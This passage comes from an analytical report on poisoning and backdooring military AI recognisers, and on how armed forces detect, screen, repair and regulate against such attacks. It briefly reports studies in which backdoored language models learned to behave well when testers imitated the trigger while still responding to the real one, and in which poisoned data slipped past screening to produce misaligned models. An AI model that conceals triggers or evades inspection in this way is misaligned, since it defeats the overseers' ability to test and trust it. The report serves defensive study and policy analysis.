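Physical conditions weaken the attack far more. The researchers fixed printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet. Digital versions of the patches had reduced detection to almost nothing, but the printed ones stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at realistic distances.

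Even a nearly perfect patch would have difficulty hiding a vehicle in video. If the patch works in 99% of frames, the model still identifies the vehicle in one frame out of 100. At 30 frames a second, that is about once every 3.3 seconds, which is often enough for software to track the vehicle.

In the radar test, the researchers simulated metal reflectors on vehicles, which reduced the detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%. Retraining on images with reflectors restored it to 56%. In a test on voice recordings, a sophisticated attack reduced speaker identification accuracy from 82% to 70%, while simply lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32%. They conclude that an enemy often has cheaper and more effective ways to hide than attacking the AI.

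Some of this also applies to backdoors. A trigger has to be visible to the sensor, and whoever displays it can't choose the enemy's viewing angle. The 100-foot limit doesn't apply, because a poisoner can pick a large, simple marking and train the model to respond to it at long range. The video calculation also applies to triggers, so at the 96% success rate of the filmed umbrella test, a model would still spot the target about every 0.8 seconds on average, although the correct frames might bunch together and leave longer gaps. Poisoning that makes a model misjudge a whole class of vehicle avoids both problems because it needs no marking.

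Reflectors make a radar trigger more practical than a painted one would be, because they are cheap and portable, and several of them facing different ways cover most angles. However, they also show up as bright spots that invite a closer look. Retraining fixed the model in the reflector study because its owners knew what to show it, but the owners of a backdoored model don't know the trigger until someone uses it and they notice. Zhang and colleagues' timetable for software updates suggests that a fix could then reach the field within hours of being ready, although developing it might take days or weeks. A backdoor may therefore work only in the opening phase of a conflict, which gives the attacker a reason to save it until then.

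Retraining also gives the enemy a new way to tamper with training data. A force that updates its models with battlefield images is training them on scenes the enemy helped arrange, and the faster it updates them, the less time it has to check the images.

Zhang and colleagues set aside attacks from inside the network partly because an intruder there could do worse things than fool a classifier. This is also a strong reason to doubt that an adversary would choose poisoning, since someone who can edit training data can perhaps steal war plans or shut systems down. But those attacks end when the defenders expel the intruder, whereas poisoned data can go on doing harm. The trained model may also move from a lightly guarded development network to an isolated operational one that the intruder could never enter. The RAND team still advises the Pentagon to give priority to protecting training data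 and model weights.

The biggest obstacle for an attacker may be not knowing whether the backdoor will work. The attacker usually can't test the victim's finished model, and the victim may replace that model before the war starts. Few commanders would trust an untested backdoor to get a column of tanks past enemy drones. Premise 4 therefore looks false for an army that wants to hide some vehicles next month. It is more plausible for a state that prepares years ahead, already has access, and treats any success as a bonus in addition to camouflage and jamming.

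### Who would try it

Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers, since they have the money and a record of sabotaging critical technology. They think terrorist groups might try but would probably manage only crude poisoning of public data, and that criminals have easier ways to make money. Hershkovitz counts criminals and commercial rivals among the potential attackers and considers the barriers to an attack low. Banerjee and Aarne's narrower list fits military targets better, because criminals seeking money gain nothing from making a drone fail to detect tanks.

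Banerjee and Aarne doubt that states would currently invest much in merely degrading a model, partly because AI is not yet instrumental to weapons development. That reason has weakened now that the Pentagon is reportedly using AI to generate hundreds of target recommendations in Iran, according to the Brennan Center. An enemy has an obvious motive to make such systems less reliable.

The most open statements of intent come from US officers. *Negative, suppression is VOID* urged the United States in 2021 to invest in ways of deceiving enemy AI. Conti goes further, proposing covert poisoning of Chinese and Russian military models, including in peacetime. The expected gain is partly psychological, because commanders who distrust their targeting software may go back to slower human methods. These are personal views and don't establish US policy, but they show that the idea appeals to some military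 professionals, and some of their counterparts elsewhere have probably thought of it too. Conti expects retaliation and considers the United States particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data.

### Legal objections and civilian data

Conti would run these operations under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress. That would settle who may authorise them under US law, but not whether they comply with international law. The law of armed conflict applies only during armed conflict, but Conti recommends following its principles in peacetime too, and uses them to answer the main objections.

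One objection to poisoning is that it could harm civilians who use the same models. Conti responds by proposing to target only data for military systems, such as those used for reconnaissance. This is reasonable for a closed military dataset but fails for resources that civilians also use. Bresnick and Probasco warn that corrupting data as a military strategy could profoundly affect civilian uses of data. They also note that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. Opposing forces may thus depend on the same products, so a state that poisoned one could harm its own side. Lohn proposes an international dialogue on which resources should be off-limits, starting with datasets for self-driving cars, since poisoning those would mainly harm civilians.

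A corrupted weapon might also strike the wrong people. Conti would limit this risk with triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. In experiments, however, triggers have spread to classes of object that the attacker never marked, which gives some reason to doubt that they can be confined this way. Civilians could also be endangered if the enemy discovers that its model has been labeling military trucks as civilian, because it may then stop trusting that label altogether. Conti acknowledges that the enemy could blame the United States for any civilian deaths, and proposes careful targeting and a prepared public response.

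Military necessity requires a concrete advantage, yet Conti concedes that poisoning would only make misidentification more likely. That is a weak reason to accept risks to civilians, though many lawful operations also have uncertain results.

Civilian data could also lose protection through military use. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026), which discusses strikes on Amazon's cloud infrastructure, argues that commercial data centres may become more plausible targets as they support military AI. By analogy, a state might claim that a public dataset became a fair target once an enemy's armed forces trained on it. The analogy is imperfect, because bombing a building is plainly an attack in the legal sense, while altering a file may not be.

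### Mistaking a malfunction for an attack

A state whose AI fails in a crisis may not know whether an enemy caused the failure. *Implications of Adversarial AI on Strategic Stability*, a RAND Europe study for the UK foreign ministry, identifies this uncertainty as a path to escalation. It also warns that states may doubt their own deterrent if they think its AI is vulnerable, and that attacking AI may be easier than defending it. RAND Europe conducted the study between September 2025 and February 2026, using a literature review, interviews, an expert workshop and five attack scenarios.

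Suppose a missile-warning model misses a launch during an exercise, and its owners find mislabelled images in the training data. They could conclude that a rival was preparing a first strike, even though a careless contractor had mislabelled the images. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that failures in AI systems that support military decisions can lead to unintended escalation even when a person remains formally in control.

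Ambiguity can also calm a crisis, because a government that can't prove sabotage may choose to treat the failure as a technical fault. Which effect would dominate is a matter of judgement, and the RAND Europe study had no observed crisis to draw on, so it relies on expert opinion and scenarios. It acknowledges that the threat to stability may arise only in the longer term, because armed forces are still integrating AI. It recommends that states review each attack to establish its source and effects, and plan to restore failed systems quickly, which would give leaders less reason to act before they know the cause.

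## How militaries try to detect poisoning and assure their systems

### Why accuracy tests miss backdoors

Premise 5 is that the failure escapes both the tests before deployment and the operators afterwards. An ordinary accuracy test will rarely reveal a backdoor with a rare trigger. Suppose the trigger occurs by chance in one image in a million. The probability that a test set of 10,000 images contains it at least once is

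1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

Even if a test of 10,000 images included the trigger, it would probably show only one extra error, lowering a model's score from 95.00% to 94.99%. A larger test would barely help. If the trigger appears in one in a million images, testers would need about three million images for a 95% chance of including it, and a model with 95% accuracy would make about 150,000 ordinary errors on them.

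Common triggers are easier to find. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, describes a hypothetical model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues but classifies anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. Many soldiers wear patches, so a realistic test would probably expose this fault.

A backdoored model can also score higher than a clean one in testing. Test images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so if an attacker has poisoned 1% of that collection, about 1% of the test images carry both the trigger and the attacker's label. The backdoored model gains points by matching those labels. Testers can avoid this by collecting and labelling their own images.

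The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, says that testing a model against every possible trigger is intractable. It advises the Air Force to make poisoning hard to carry out and to run monitors that check for falling performance. Testers would check a monitor by planting a backdoor and seeing whether the monitor detects the failure. Monitoring is sensible against poisoning that makes a model worse overall, but a backdoor that hides six trucks for one afternoon may not lower average performance enough to set off an alarm.

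### Provenance records and signed data

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single pixel of an image produces a different code. If a supplier signs the hash with a private key, the developer can confirm that the file came from that supplier and that nobody has altered it since. The developer can then detect changes an intruder makes to stored images, unless the intruder also steals the key. Signing does not detect images that were already poisoned when the supplier signed them.

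*AI Data Security* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency with other US agencies and partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends hashes, digital signatures and provenance records. The guidance also covers datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the pictures. An attacker can buy an expired address and put a different picture there, but a hash taken when the curator first checked the picture would reveal the swap. A hash cannot reveal vandalism that was already in a Wikipedia snapshot when the hash was taken.

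The National Academies also recommend "zero trust" for all Air Force AI systems, which means that a network checks the identity and permissions of every user and program at each request, instead of trusting whatever is already inside. That would hinder an intruder who has broken into one computer, but not a labeller with permission to edit the labels. The National Academies accept that zero trust may not cover public training data. They also note that separating training data from operational networks limits what an intruder can reach but slows updates that use fresh battlefield images.

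Provenance records may be most valuable after a failure. An armed force that discovers a poisoned dataset needs to know which models were trained on it, and without records it would have to suspect all of them.

### Screening the training data

Screening means checking training data for labels that don't match the image, near-duplicates, and images whose features are far from those of others in their class. It should catch many crude label switches. Small military datasets are easier to screen because people can look at every image.

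Clean-label poisoning, in which poisoned samples are made to look valid, is harder to screen out, and Hershkovitz judges that screening tools struggle with it. Research on language models supports this. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which poisoning 0.5% of the human preference data used to train a model could produce harmful behaviour, and simple checks for anomalous data did not stop it. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that harmful training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

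### Inspecting the finished model

A buyer who never sees the training data can still examine the model. This was the purpose of IARPA's TrojAI programme, which started work in 2020. Reese and colleagues wrote its final report. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped to run contests in which research teams submitted software to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones in hidden test sets. The contests included image classifiers, object detectors, language models and cybersecurity tools.

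The teams settled on two main methods. One is weight analysis, which checks a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is quick and works best on small models when the inspector has similar models, known to be clean or poisoned, for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect this way.

In trigger inversion, software takes each label and searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to almost any image. If one label's pattern is far smaller than the rest, it may be a planted trigger. This takes much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the contests.

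Inversion also produces an image of the trigger that an inspector can examine, though it is often unrecognisable. In a separate competition, one team recovered the triggers from an image classifier with 16 backdoors, and 100 people tried to identify each one from eight options. Using that team's images, 92% recognised a clownfish and 45% a green star, but only 3% recognised an apple, fewer than would be expected from random guessing.

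The detection scores below are ROC-AUC values, which measure the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The four best detectors all scored 1 on a set of language models in which the poisoned models had triggers that worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst was roughly the same as guessing.

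Twelve models is a small sample, and an earlier contest gave a more encouraging result. When detectors examined models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors lowered the median score by less than 0.05, so a weak backdoor is not always harder to find. But a trigger that works only half the time may give an attacker a better chance of escaping inspection, and a force with many vehicles to hide might accept such a trigger.

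Even the good scores probably overstate how well the detectors would work against a real attack. Teams could train their software on sample models that resembled the hidden ones, but a real attacker would supply no samples. Reese and colleagues report that detectors easily overfitted to the conditions of a particular contest. Some were very sensitive to details such as how long the developer had trained the model. One method that examines which parts of an input drive a decision scored up to 0.99 on models that detect malicious PDF files, but they warn that it may not work for object detection, which many military drones need. The programme also left models with more than about seven billion parameters largely untested, and commercial language models in military use are probably much larger.

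Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of querying will reveal. The attacker must control training, so the result matters more for pretrained models than for poisoned datasets.

### What a positive scan means

Most of a good scanner's alarms can still be false when few models are poisoned. In a hypothetical example, an armed force scans 10,000 models, of which 1% are poisoned, with a scanner that catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. The scanner would flag 90 poisoned models and 495 clean ones, so about 85% of its alarms would be false.

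| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean models | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Of the 585 flagged models, 90 (about 15%) are poisoned. The scan is still informative, because a flagged model is 15 times more likely to be poisoned than one picked at random, and a model that passes has only about a 0.1% chance of being poisoned. If just one model in a thousand were poisoned, fewer than 2% of flagged models would be poisoned.

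A second scanner with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. About 77% of the models that both scanners flagged would then be poisoned, although relying on both would miss 19 poisoned models instead of 10. But the two scanners may make the same mistakes. Reese and colleagues found that clean models often develop "natural" backdoors by learning shortcuts, such as linking cows with grass, and that these set off false alarms. An enemy could exploit such a shortcut without having planted it, so the alarm may still be a good reason to reject the model even though no one sabotaged it.

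A false alarm does less harm when the model is easy to replace. A developer choosing among free pretrained models can discard a suspicious one and use another, but it is much harder to justify discarding the only recogniser trained on a rare type of radar image.

### Red teams

A red team attacks its own side's system to find weaknesses. Finding a working trigger confirms the poisoning, but a failed search proves little because the team may not have tried the right trigger. Red teams are probably more useful for testing data controls. They can add harmless altered examples to a copy of the training data and measure how many the screeners catch.

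The National Academies want Air Force red teams to study two kinds of enemy, one that breaks into networks and one that influences training only through camouflage and deception. They warn that research relies on benchmark datasets that poorly represent operations, and that defences prepared for known attacks don't work against novel ones. But they doubt that attacks needing unimpeded access to a model would be practical against properly protected Air Force systems. This is reassuring about intruders, but much less so about models that already contain a backdoor when the Air Force receives them.

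The GARD programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, produced public software for staging evasion and poisoning attacks and measuring defences against them. A later DARPA programme, SABER, aims to build a red team that can assess AI-enabled battlefield systems.

Retraining a model on the failures a red team finds can make a backdoor harder to detect. Hubinger and colleagues found that such training sometimes taught language models with hidden backdoors to recognise their triggers more precisely. The models then behaved well when testers imitated the trigger but still responded to the real one.

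### Other sensors and human reviewers

Sensor fusion combines several kinds of sensor so that one misled sensor or model does not decide the result. How much it helps depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose a trigger makes a camera model miss a marked truck 95% of the time, while a radar model with no backdoor misses 20% of all trucks. If a detection by either model raises an alert, and their misses are independent, the truck escapes only when both fail:

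0.95 × 0.20 = 19%

If the system requires both models to agree, it misses the truck 96% of the time. A commander might well choose this stricter rule before a strike because it reduces the risk of hitting the wrong vehicle, but the rule also makes it easier for a backdoor to hide a target. One answer is to take a closer look when either sensor detects a target but require agreement before anyone fires.

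Fusion also fails when the models share a weakness. Developers may build both models from the same pretrained model, or use the camera model's output to label the radar images, which copies its errors into the radar model. A learned program that sets how much weight to give each sensor can also have a backdoor. Small, cheap drones may carry only one camera, which leaves no second sensor to fuse.

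Software can also check each input as it arrives. Reese and colleagues' STRIP method overlays an incoming image with others. The model's answer for an ordinary image changes as the overlays obscure it, but a strong trigger tends to keep producing the attacker's label. Another team blurred images, assuming that triggers consist of fine detail. Blurring would probably do little against the coarse pattern of light and dark in Dräger and colleagues' satellite experiment, and it could erase a distant vehicle.

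A person who looks at a clear picture of a tank labelled "civilian truck" will usually see the mistake, but they may never look at the picture. A model raises no alert when it misses an object, and an analyst with thousands of hours of video checks mainly what the model has flagged. Confidence scores help little, since a model that has learned its trigger well can assign high confidence to the wrong answer. The National Academies found that the effect of attacks on people working with AI was not well understood. Reviewing a random sample of the images in which the model found nothing would give analysts some chance of catching a missed target, but it would take time.

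### Withdrawal and repair

Once someone notices a failure, the quickest remedy is to switch the model off or return to an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version works only if that version lacks the backdoor. The National Academies suggest considering "battle reserve" models. These would protect against poisoning if developers had trained them on separate data.

Repair is less certain. TrojAI judged repairs by a measure called fidelity. For a poisoned model it is

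fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀

where A is the attack success rate, C is clean accuracy, and 0 and 1 mean before and after the repair. A repair that removes the backdoor but ruins the model therefore scores badly. On classifiers of street signs, simply deleting some of the weights left triggers working 24% of the time and reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51%. A better method used a second network to correct the classifier's internal signals. Triggers then worked 7% of the time, and clean accuracy was at least 96%. But the second network had learned its job from 288 other street-sign classifiers, half of them poisoned, and few armed forces could assemble such a collection for their own models.

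Another method, SEAM, trains a model on random labels until it loses both its ability to perform its task and its backdoor, then retrains it for the task on a small set of trusted images. Reese and colleagues call it promising but still consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because defenders can't be sure that a repaired model is clean. Replacing the model is safer, but the developer must first remove the poisoned data, or training will recreate the backdoor.

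Premise 5 is therefore nearly true of ordinary accuracy tests but only partly true of a well-defended system. Hershkovitz judges that "no single defensive layer can reliably prevent poisoning," and the evidence supports this. Several layers work better if they fail for different reasons. Signed files and label checks both let through a clean-label attack by an insider, so using both adds little against that attacker. Radar and a camera are a stronger pair because they fail for different reasons.

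### What US law requires and what the Pentagon is known to do

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 gives the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). The policy must cover model tampering and supply-chain attacks and set standards for testing and monitoring. The Pentagon also had to report to Congress on its existing practices by 31 August 2026.

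AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework that covers insider threats, adversarial tampering and "data poisoning risks" in the supply chain. (The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists poisoning under section 1512 instead.) The framework also covers training data and the software used to evaluate a model's trustworthiness. Contractors will have to follow it once the Pentagon writes it into procurement rules, but the section's only deadline is for a progress report to Congress.

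Section 1513 gives priority to the most capable AI systems and requires the Pentagon to weigh security against delays to development. A small recogniser on a cheap drone might therefore get lighter protection than a large language model, even though its errors could be more immediately dangerous. Section 1533 sets up a team to write requirements for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* by the advocacy group ARI. A Lawfare commentary cautions that the Pentagon may put less emphasis on safety in this assessment work than the provision's text suggests, but describes Congress and the Pentagon as broadly agreed on AI cybersecurity.

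The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft from May 2026, goes further on reporting. Section 1501 would create a central programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Contractors and subcontractors at any tier could report problems without retaliation. For the most serious problems, the Pentagon would have to confirm that any planned fix was in place before it continued using the system. Central reporting would suit poisoning well, since one bad dataset can affect many models. Section 1512 would speed up the deployment of new AI models, which could leave less time to inspect them. Section 1513 would update the rules on autonomous weapons, including how quickly testers must recheck a system.

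The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it in mid-October with a separate version from a Senate committee, so these provisions were still proposals then. Another bill, S. 4656, lists poisoning and compromise of the training supply chain among the problems it covers.

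Much less is public about what the Pentagon does in practice. The National Security Agency's guidance and the National Academies' recommendations are advice. The National Academies found in 2023 that the Pentagon was applying zero trust only to its enterprise systems. The TrojAI results come from models that researchers built to test backdoor detection. There appears to be no public report of anyone scanning a fielded military target recogniser for backdoors, although armed forces would have good reason to keep such a scan secret.

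Hershkovitz, whose study had support from Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry, recommends controls that apply earlier in the supply chain, though these are not Israeli policy. He wants governments to treat public datasets and model repositories as part of the national security attack surface, and to require provenance controls when people create datasets and models. The US provisions mostly reach suppliers through defence contracts, so they have little effect on a volunteer who edits Wikipedia or uploads a free model. Hershkovitz also advises agencies to assume that some poisoning will succeed and to hold wargames in which analysts receive plausible but unreliable AI output.
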